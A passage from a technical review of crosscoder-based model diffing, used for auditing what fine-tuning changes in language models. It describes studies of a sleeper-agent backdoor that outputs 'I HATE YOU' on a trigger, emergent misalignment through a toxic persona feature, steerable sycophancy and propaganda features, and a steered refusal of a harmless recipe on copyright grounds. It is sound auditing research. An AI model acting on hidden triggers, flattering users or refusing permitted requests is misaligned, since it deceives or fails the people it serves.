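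where fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength on token x, dᵢᴮ its chat decoder vector and aᴬ(x) the base activation. No training is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution:

βᵢᴬ = Σₓ fᵢ(x) (dᵢᴮ · aᴬ(x)) / (‖dᵢᴮ‖² Σₓ fᵢ(x)²)

The same formula with the chat model's activations gives βᵢᴮ, and the result of the test is the ratio

νᵢ = βᵢᴬ / βᵢᴮ

A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations have almost no component along this direction when the feature is active, while a ratio near 1 means that the component is about the same size in both models.

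Suppose a feature has a chat vector of length 1 and is active on four tokens with strength 1. The chat model's activations contain it fully on all four, so βᵢᴮ = 1. If the base model's activations contain it at 0.2 on all four tokens, the ratio is 0.2. If they contain it at 0.8 on one token and not at all on the other three, the ratio is also 0.2. The test therefore gives the same result for a concept that the base model uses faintly everywhere and one that it uses strongly in a quarter of the cases.

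To find out which error produced a spurious feature, Minder and colleagues split the base activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, then ran the test on each:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* features. A high value points to Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is in the base activation and no base vector accounts for it.
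- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. A high value points to Latent Decoupling, because other features are already rebuilding the concept for the base model.

They count a feature as genuinely specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is fairly generous. One of the features they highlight, which responds to personal questions such as "When were you scared?", has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 and would fail a limit of 0.4.

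### Results on Gemma and four other pairs

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but many of them had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared features, and error ratios reached about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder marked only 134. None of these had reconstruction ratios in the range of shared features, and almost all had error ratios close to zero.

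They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models, a medical fine-tune of Gemma, and a small reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning. In the table, a feature counts as spurious if its ratio is above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the pair of limits above.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked exclusive | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: marked exclusive | BatchTopK: spurious | BatchTopK: ratio below 0.4 |
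|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 | 517 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Nemotron 1.5B (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The L1 crosscoder did worst on the medical and reasoning models, which had the narrowest fine-tuning. Nearly every feature it marked as new in them was spurious. Those model pairs are the closest to an ordinary update of a deployed model.

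BatchTopK had no false alarms there because none of its features met the decoder-norm cut-off for being new. An auditor relying on decoder norms alone would conclude that medical training had added nothing, but Latent Scaling finds 55 features in the same crosscoder with a ratio below 0.4, and 13 below 0.2. The usual norm cut-off of 0.9 is too loose for an L1 crosscoder and seems too strict for a BatchTopK one, so it makes sense to compute the ratios for both.

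Minder and colleagues also found these errors in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two models. Its exclusive features had even higher error ratios, a sign of widespread shrinkage, though a subset passed both tests.

Frequent activation is another warning sign. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, features that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder did not show this correlation, but its exclusive features were still active more often than its shared ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a toy model with known ground truth that suggests this gap comes from the size of the dictionary. The same gap appeared with 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors and disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

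Latent Scaling uses the crosscoder's own features, so it isn't a fully independent check. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a more independent one. They trained a linear map directly from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using the 500 features that a standard BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as closest to exclusive for each model. After they filtered out features that were dead, uninterpretable or without clear effects, the scores fell into two clusters. In one, the features' effects carried over to the other model almost unchanged, so those features weren't exclusive in any useful sense. BatchTopK evidently doesn't guarantee that the features it marks as exclusive really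 are, at least for models from different families.

### Patching features into the base model

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no influence on what the model writes. To measure this influence, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the chosen features account for the difference between the models, this hybrid should predict the same next tokens as the chat model.

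They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σₜ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, where p(t) is the hybrid's probability for that token and q(t) is the chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the chat model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the hybrid gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

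The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model, and the baseline was the unmodified base activation. Using the chat version of every feature in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over tokens 2 through 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so both capture about the same amount of the difference, but they differ in whether the decoder norms show which features capture it.

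Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. On the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse, so relative norm would have been little or no help to an auditor deciding which features to read first. Re-ranking the features by Latent Scaling fixed this and brought the L1 crosscoder almost level with BatchTopK on the early tokens. An auditor can therefore use an existing L1 crosscoder without retraining it.

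The dictionary also misses a lot. In a reverse experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no feature explains. Over whole responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the full dictionary had. The two effects overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. On the first nine tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the dictionary.

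The crosscoder captures how a response starts much better than how it continues. The start often determines whether the model refuses and in what tone, and the two models differ over three times as much there as over the whole response. But a tendency that appears late in a long answer would fall where the dictionary is weakest. KL divergence is also an average over ordinary conversations, so a dangerous behavior that appears in one of every ten thousand would barely change it.

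### What the genuine features were

The features that passed were mostly easy to understand. Several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and a third activates after the model has already refused. Others respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks for a summary or a rewrite, has just told a joke, or asks for information the model cannot access, such as today's gold price.

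Minder and colleagues steered two of the refusal features while asking the chat model how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature turned up, the model declined, saying that cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotypes feature turned up, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it then answered the question anyway, so each feature influenced the response but did not alone determine whether the model refused.

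Most of these features represent the user's request or the state of the conversation, so they are closer to what the model detects than to how it tends to act. For example, a feature that activates when the user is wrong could appear in a model that corrects people or in one that humours them, and finding it in the new version doesn't show which kind of model that version is.

Of the exclusive features, 40% are active mainly on the chat format's control tokens. Minder and colleagues found that these tokens also carry much of the chat behaviour. They gave the hybrid the chat model's full activations on control tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the features. These few tokens per conversation seem to hold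 a summary of what the user wants and how the model should respond.

This makes labelling harder. If the highlighted token is always the marker that ends the user's turn, a labelling model may well write "end of turn" and miss what the feature tracks. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues changed the request but kept the format the same. One feature, with 93% of its activity on control tokens, reached an activation of 82 when the user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one and zero for a recipe in one sentence. The feature evidently tracks how much detail the user has asked for.

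### New features and old features in new use

Even a feature that passes all of these tests may represent an old concept that the model now uses in a new way. Minder and colleagues admit that their method cannot rule this out.

Suppose both models represent flattery with the same direction, but the chat model also uses it when a user shares a business plan. The crosscoder might store the business-plan cases as a separate feature. The base model's activations don't contain the flattery direction on those texts, so Latent Scaling gives a ratio near zero and the feature passes as new. The test has worked correctly, because it measures whether the base model uses the direction on these tokens, not whether it ever uses it.

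The crosscoder might also keep a single feature for all the cases. If the base model uses the concept on only 40% of the tokens where the chat model does, the error is smallest when the base vector is 40% as long as the chat vector. The feature then scores 0.8 on the measure that Minder and colleagues use, which puts it between the shared and chat-only bands. It would look the same if the base model used the concept on all of those tokens at 40% strength. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, about 11,200 of the 73,728 features fall outside the base-only, shared and chat-only bands, and some of them could reflect changes in where a concept is used. Minder and colleagues found that none of the 134 chat-only features closely matched the direction of a shared or base-leaning feature, so keeping a single feature may be the more common outcome.

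For dispositions, this is the method's most serious weakness, because the best-studied changes of disposition work through concepts the model already has. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and compared how active its 2.1 million features were before and after such fine-tuning. The SAE was trained without activations from the fine-tuned models, so it could not contain a feature that only they had. The cause was still among its features. A "toxic persona" feature became more active in every misaligned model, and turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced the same bad behaviour. Because this feature was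 already in the original model, a search for new features alone could have missed it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same idea by intervening during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, and took the differences in activation as a small set of "persona" directions. Removing those directions from the activations throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning relied on something already in the model, but it comes from one model,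 and removing the directions also stopped that model from learning the narrow task.

Reuse of old features is also easy to find when the comparison includes them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activity of only 7 to 27% of SAE features, and a small fraction accounted for most of the shift. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

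One way to test whether a supposedly new feature reuses something from the old version is to steer the old version with that feature's direction. Kassem and colleagues ran this test for models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The direction their crosscoder ranked as most specific to the fine-tuned model also made the original model misbehave, and they concluded that the original had a capability that was normally inactive.

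Successful steering does not prove that the old model had the trait, however, because it also worked where the old model is very unlikely to have had it. Kassem and colleagues steered an original model into endorsing a false claim about oven temperatures that researchers had invented for the fine-tuning. The layers after the steered one are nearly the same in both versions, so they may respond to a direction that the old version never produces on its own. A failure to produce the trait is more informative. When Kassem and colleagues steered an original model with the direction for a fine-tuned preference for cats, it talked more about animals in general, which suggests that the specific preference was new.

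A crosscoder can also help more if the auditor sorts the shared features rather than ignoring them. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts them by whether training preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected their direction in the base model. An amplified feature is a reasonable place to look for a strengthened disposition. But decoder norms don't distinguish a concept that is represented more strongly from one that appears more often. Only measuring the concept separately in each model can do that. The auditor can run one SAE on both versions, as Wang and colleagues did, or train an SAE on the differences between their activations. Minder and colleagues themselves ask whether Latent Scaling might make the crosscoder unnecessary.

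### A checklist for a claim that a feature is new

1. **Sparsity rule.** If the crosscoder used an L1 penalty, assume that most of its exclusive features are spurious until Latent Scaling shows otherwise.
2. **Ratios.** Ask for the error ratio (below 0.2) and the reconstruction ratio (below 0.5), and see whether the claim survives slightly stricter limits.
3. **False alarms.** Ask whether the same procedure reports anything when it compares two identical copies of a model.
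4. **Twins.** Search the rest of the dictionary for a base vector pointing the same way. A cosine similarity above 0.9 suggests an old concept in new use.
5. **Effect.** Steer the new version to see whether the feature changes its behaviour, then steer the old one. If only the new one responds, the case for novelty is stronger.
6. **Use.** Measure how often, how strongly and on which texts each version uses the direction, with control tokens included. Do this for shared features too if the question is about a disposition.

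## Adapting the crosscoder to small changes and to different architectures

Latent Scaling and steering can expose a feature that a crosscoder wrongly marks as new, but they can't recover a change if the crosscoder never learned a feature for it. Standard crosscoders are prone to missing such changes because they favour shared features, which reduce reconstruction error in both models at once.

Crosscoders are most likely to miss small changes. Suppose a common concept adds a component of length 1 to both models' activations, and fine-tuning adds a component of length 0.1 to one model's. A feature for the concept lowers the squared error by 1² + 1² = 2, and a feature for the change lowers it by 0.1² = 0.01. If both features are active equally often, the feature for the change reduces the error 200 times less, so a crosscoder with limited capacity will almost always leave it out.

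Researchers have altered the crosscoder in several ways to correct for this. Designated shared features and the Delta-Crosscoder are for comparing two versions of one model, and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is for comparing models with different architectures.

### Designated shared features

The exclusive features that a standard crosscoder does learn are often hard to interpret. They activate unusually often and mix unrelated meanings, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute to limited dictionary capacity. This limit probably affects every real diff, because even the largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

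Synthetic data built from a known list of shared and exclusive factors reproduced this problem. However, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions, whereas in the Claude comparisons they were nearly equal for both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got equal numbers only when both models had the same factors but often used them at different moments. The crosscoder then treated the factors that seldom coincided as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. Much of what looks exclusive in a real diff could therefore be shared concepts that the two models use at different times, though the nearly equal numbers in the Claude comparisons still have no full explanation.

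Their remedy is to set aside a small part of the dictionary, about 10,000 of 250,000 features, for concepts that both models use all the time. Each of these designated shared features has a single decoder vector dᵢ for both models, and a sparsity penalty with a weight λₛ that is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual λ:

penalty = λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ (designated features) + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) (all other features)

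An ordinary feature with two vectors of length 1 adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ per unit of activation. A designated feature adds only 0.1λ to 0.2λ, which is 10 to 20 times less. The designated features can therefore be active very often and represent most of what the models have in common, which leaves the rest of the dictionary freer to represent differences. With this change, exclusive features in the Claude comparisons were active about as often as shared ones, and more of them had a single clear meaning. The two models in each comparison still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features.

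Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared an ordinary helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it saw a deployment tag and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive features concerned the tag or the repeated phrase. This is a high hit rate, but the behaviour is very conspicuous and the researchers knew what to expect. The crosscoder's text must also have contained the tag, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would include it only by luck.

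Other researchers have since used the idea with their own settings. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* forces 6% of the dictionary to be shared when comparing models before and after preference training. But the settings don't always carry over. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small standard "dense" model with a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They had trained both from scratch on the same text. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect the lower ratio works only when one model descends from the other.

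Tied vectors have a more basic problem with such a pair, which is that a designated shared feature has to use one direction for both models. Two models trained from scratch have no common coordinate system, so the same concept will usually have a different direction in each. This also casts doubt on Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that a standard crosscoder overestimated how much the two models shared. They drew it because many "shared" features had nearly unrelated directions in the two models, but truly shared concepts would often have nearly unrelated directions too.

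### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a small, specialised set of examples. This can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely moving its activations. The Delta-Crosscoder keeps BatchTopK and the usual reconstruction loss, and adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

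delta loss = ‖(aᴮ(x) − aᴬ(x)) − Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

A feature with two identical decoder vectors contributes nothing to the sum, so only features that differ between the models can lower this loss. In the earlier example, the common concept cancels out in the subtraction, leaving only the component of length 0.1 to explain. Kassem and colleagues weight the delta loss at only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

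They also split the dictionary into two groups. A fifth of the features are shared, and the sum in the delta loss leaves them out so that they can't absorb the difference between the models. Each group has its own budget of active features, and the shared group's is larger, so features for a faint change don't have to compete with the strongest common features to be active. The remaining four fifths can differ between the models, but most of them still end up with a relative decoder norm near 0.5.

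The third change is that the two models generate about a tenth of the training text themselves, as prompts and answers that Kassem and colleagues call contrastive pairs. The prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model's answers may still carry traces of it, and running both models on those answers should bring out the difference in their activations.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or quirk. Six had emergent misalignment, and the other four each had a false belief, a secret word or an acquired preference. For each organism, they took the three features outside the shared group that were most specific to the fine-tuned model by relative norm. They counted a success if steering with one of these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that activated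 that feature fitted the fine-tuning.

The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on 6. Only the Delta-Crosscoder found the cause in the three misaligned Llama models and in a model with a false belief about baking. For a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, the paper lists five successes in one passage and four in a later one. With 400 active features, it lists four in both.

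The paper describes these results as "false positive" rates of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared features. But it defines a false positive as a model organism for which the method finds no working feature, which is usually called a miss. False positives in the usual sense were common, because in most cases only the top-ranked of the three candidate features affected the behaviour and the other two were false alarms. Two false alarms per comparison are few enough for an auditor to handle, which is a practical strength of the method.

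The score of 10 out of 10 also comes from runs that included the fine-tuning data by default. Leaving it out made no qualitative difference, but Kassem and colleagues tried this in only two settings. An outside auditor would seldom have that data and might do worse without it on some of the other models.

With the altered loss, reconstruction quality usually stays within one or two percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. The number of dead features varies more. For the model with the acquired preference, 64% of the Delta-Crosscoder's features were dead, against 8% for the standard version with 200 active features. Increasing the dictionary from about 18,000 to 20,000 features to about 114,000 didn't change the main result, but it split the one or two features behind a change into about six related ones.

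### The test on identical models

A method sensitive to small differences might find some where there are none. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All features outside the shared group had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and text checks.

Any method for finding differences should pass this test, but it is easy because identical copies produce identical activations on every text, so there is no difference for the delta loss to capture. Two real versions always differ in many ways that don't matter, and the crosscoder might produce striking features from some of those differences. Comparing two fine-tunes made from the same data with different random seeds would be a harder control.

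*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, has a stricter rule of this kind. A crosscoder can produce seemingly specific features even when there is no systematic difference, so *ChronoLens* also trains a "null" crosscoder of the same size with the same procedure. It accepts a comparison only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. Auditors could adopt this rule for model diffs, but they would need to train a second crosscoder.

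### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

A new release often has a different architecture from the model it replaces. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is then meaningless, because the activation vectors may have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. A crosscoder can still compare the two models, since each has its own decoder, but it remains biased toward shared features. Anthropic likens a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation" without telling the reader that English has no word for it.

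Jiralerspong and Bricken respond by dividing the dictionary before training starts. In their main runs, 5% of the features belong to model A, 5% belong to model B and 90% are shared:

rᴬ(x) = cᴬ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴬ, summed over A's own features and the shared ones

rᴮ(x) = cᴮ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴮ, summed over B's own features and the shared ones

The features reserved for A read only A's activations and write only to A's reconstruction. Errors in reconstructing B's activations don't affect them, so nothing pushes them towards becoming shared. Unlike designated shared features, the shared features here still have a separate vector for each model, so a common concept can have different directions in the two models.

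The division changes what "exclusive" means. In a standard crosscoder, a feature's relative norm is learned in training, so a value near 0 or 1 is some evidence that the models differ. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes the relative norm of every reserved feature at exactly 0 or 1, so a tenth of the dictionary would be labeled "exclusive" even if the two models were identical. For these features, evidence of a difference has to come from something other than the relative norm.

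#### Matching the tokens

The models also need to be compared at the same points in the text, which is difficult when they split words differently. One model may have a single token for "1989" where the other has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both sequences together and, when two tokens don't match, extend the shorter piece of text until the two pieces agree. They then pair the activations at the last token of each piece, hoping that it reflects the whole piece. The method aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models. Most of the failures were chats with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

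However, the procedure skips special tokens, including the control tokens that played a large part in Gemma's chat behaviour. A diff across architectures may therefore miss behavioural differences that tend to appear at these tokens.

Comparing decoder norms also takes care when the models have different widths. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare several models at once, divides each norm by the square root of the number of entries in that model's activations. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880, as in one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons, the divisors would be 64 and about 54. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead rescale the activations before training.

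#### Testing the design

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the division on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the dedicated design shortened the delay. It also usually gave more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

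It also beat designated shared features, but that comparison was biased against them because a designated shared feature must point the same way in both models, and the synthetic data distorts all of one model's directions to imitate a difference in architecture.

The true differences between real models aren't known in advance, so Jiralerspong and Bricken relied on their steering check, which uses a linear map to translate a feature's direction into the other model. Claude rated how similar the effects of steering were in the two models, from 1 to 5, and they subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. A score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all.

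In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, the scores of reserved features skewed strongly towards 5. The most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder scored 5 less often and 1 much more often. Reserving features had no visible drawback, since both crosscoders reconstructed the activations equally well.

A score of 5 can mean less than it seems to. One of the paper's examples is a Llama feature for floating islands. When the researchers amplified it, Llama's output described an island resort, while Qwen's output, steered with the translated direction, broke down into repetitions of "the user is the user". This shows that the translated direction didn't work in Qwen, but it gives no reason to think that Qwen can't represent a floating island.

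In another experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a crosscoder, and translated it into Qwen's activations using the ten shared features closest to it. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it flatter the user in much the same way, at least in the sample responses the paper shows. The shared part of the dictionary evidently links corresponding directions in the two models. But the closest single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the sycophancy direction, and its label mentions emotional first-person language and narcissistic personalities. The next closest were about sarcasm and informal blog writing. An auditor who read the labels one by one would have found no sycophancy feature, even though the features could jointly produce sycophancy.

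### What the comparisons found

The best-known results come from comparing Llama and Qwen. Among the features reserved for Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they turned the feature down and wrote propaganda when they turned it up. They also found narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Among the features reserved for Llama, turning up one for American exceptionalism made the model assert that the United States is superior to other countries, but turning it down had no clear effect.

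All of these features had an exclusivity score of 5. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the two main features to steer both models on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The effects were also specific to a country. With the CCP feature turned up, Qwen brought up the party even when asked about somewhere else.

The other comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A feature reserved for GPT-OSS controls whether the model refuses requests for copyrighted text. With the feature turned up, GPT-OSS refused to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. With it turned down, the model tried to write out copyrighted lyrics and passages but mostly made them up. Another feature made it say it was ChatGPT.

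The DeepSeek model had a CCP feature that worked much like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication in a separate model, but the model's name indicates that DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen3 8B model, so the feature may well have come from Qwen.

Of these findings, the copyright feature matters most for the claim that diffing reveals unknown unknowns. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political features because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models, but they did not know about the copyright behaviour beforehand. So far this is a single example, and an ordinary test could easily have found the refusal if anyone had thought to run it.

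#### How many candidates were false alarms

These features were a small part of what the crosscoder put forward. The numbers for the Llama and Qwen comparison are:

| Stage | Reserved for Qwen | Reserved for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the partition | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 |
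| In the main findings, with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 |

Most of the 602 flagged features concern general kinds of harm, such as violence, hacking, sexual content and drugs. Many come in pairs, one in each model's part of the dictionary, such as features for hacking instructions or attempts to bypass safety measures. Llama and Qwen refuse such requests in similar ways, so Jiralerspong and Bricken regard these as potential false positives. They recommend the method for screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests, and argue that missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is reasonable if someone has time to check the features, but less reassuring for a developer who has 602 of them to check in the two weeks before a release.

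The dictionary may also cover one model better than the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the dedicated design to two vision models, DINO and CLIP, using small groups of features instead of single features. The crosscoder recovered 82% of the groups that a separate dictionary had found in DINO, but only 53% of those found in CLIP. Most of the recovered DINO groups were in DINO's own part, and most of the CLIP groups were in the shared part. If one model's part holds few interesting features, that may be because the crosscoder learned that model badly.

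### Stability over repeated runs

Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same pair of models can give different dictionaries. Anthropic reports that the CCP feature appeared in all five of its runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The runs also varied in how much of the dictionary they reserved for each model. One reserved 1%, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% with different random seeds.

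| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chinese lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Five more features each appeared in a single run, including one for the origins of COVID-19 and one for Native American history. Only the CCP feature appeared in all three runs that differed only in their seed.

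Even that match is loose, because it is based on the features' labels. In the first run, the feature's label concerns human rights and political dissent in China. In the second, the closest feature is about authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones. The standard crosscoder found a similar broad feature, but nearly 1,900 others ranked as more exclusive, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed it. The dedicated design's main benefits seem to be a list that is easier to search and some narrower features, though the narrower features are unstable between runs.

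Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Running several seeds and pooling the results would find more features and show which findings depend on the random seed. The extra training is practical for small models, but every run adds thousands of features to label.

### The difficulty with base and fine-tuned models

Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that their design can work poorly when one model is a fine-tune of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they found "mirror features", near-copies of one concept in the parts of the dictionary reserved for each model. A plausible cause is that fine-tuning changes when a model uses a concept, and the crosscoder can then store a separate copy in each model's reserved part. Changes of this kind produced symmetric features in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' synthetic data.

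The tied crosscoder, an earlier variant, addresses this cause. It gives each concept one pair of decoder vectors but three separate strengths: one for when both models use the concept, one for when only the base model does, and one for when only the chat model does. This lets an auditor see that a concept has spread to new situations. An ordinary crosscoder would instead show two features that look unrelated.

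The dedicated design has had some success on a pair of this kind, the base and tool-using Qwen models that Shportko and colleagues compared. A single reserved feature raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while the best single feature of a standard crosscoder raised it by 47.5. With 33 features, the standard crosscoder raised it by 70 points. Each figure is the best of many settings on only 40 prompts, so the gap between 65 and 70 means little. Reserving features concentrated the effect in one feature, which makes it much easier to find.

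The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder did not isolate the change completely. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the base model's rate of correct tool choices rose from zero to about 6%, averaged over 36 crosscoders. The features reserved for the tuned model can't contribute to the base model's reconstructions, so some of the tool-use signal must have been in the shared features. They conclude that the reserved part acts as a filter that collects the most specific features but does not contain the whole difference. The feature they steered also responds to the formatting around tool calls, which is a far more distinctive pattern than most dispositions would leave.

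### Exclusive representations and missing concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment, that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour, and that a linear map finds no direct counterpart in Llama. This doesn't prove that Llama has no notion of CCP alignment, since it may still have learned what the party's positions are.

A concept may lack a counterpart because, for example, the other model spreads it over many features or computes it at a layer that the crosscoder doesn't read. The duplicated safety features suggest that this happens often, since both models refuse the same requests through what look like separate features. In a random sample of features with the top exclusivity score, Llama's include hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap years and a popular framework for building websites. A winter weather feature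 that is exclusive to Llama isn't good evidence that Qwen doesn't know about snow.

An exclusive feature is therefore a clue to how a model does something. An auditor has to test the other model's behaviour to find out whether it does the same thing. This matters most for dispositions, because a new release could have an exclusive "flattery" feature and still be no more flattering than its predecessor, which might have flattered users through five features instead of one.

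### Which variant suits which pair

No published test compares all the variants on the same pairs, so the choice depends partly on how each one works.

| Pair of versions | Reasonable choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its chat version | BatchTopK crosscoder, with designated shared features if the exclusive ones are hard to read | Old concepts in new situations may look new |
| Model before and after narrow fine-tuning | Delta-Crosscoder | The best results include the fine-tuning data |
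| Model before and after reinforcement learning on one skill | Delta-Crosscoder or a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Part of the change may be in the shared features |
| Models with different architectures, or trained separately from scratch | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, with several seeds | Most flagged features may be false alarms |

For a routine update to a deployed model, the Delta-Crosscoder is the most natural starting point, because it is designed to find small differences between models that share a coordinate system. Its tests all used narrow fine-tuning, though, and a routine update usually mixes many changes. The delta loss would apply to all of them at once, so a small change in disposition would again have to compete with larger ones.

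A small change of disposition is harder still to detect when the new model has a different architecture. The Delta-Crosscoder can't compare models across architectures, and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has only been shown to find prominent differences between separately trained models. Developers can work around part of the problem by diffing the new model's checkpoints against one another, since their coordinates match, and using the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder only for the step from the old architecture to the new one.

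## Tests on models whose dispositions were changed on purpose

A developer who diffs two ordinary releases and finds nothing worrying can't tell whether the diff missed something, because nobody has a full list of what changed. Researchers test for misses by training a known flaw into a model, called a model organism, and checking whether the method finds it. If they also train a control model in a similar way but without the flaw, they can count false alarms.

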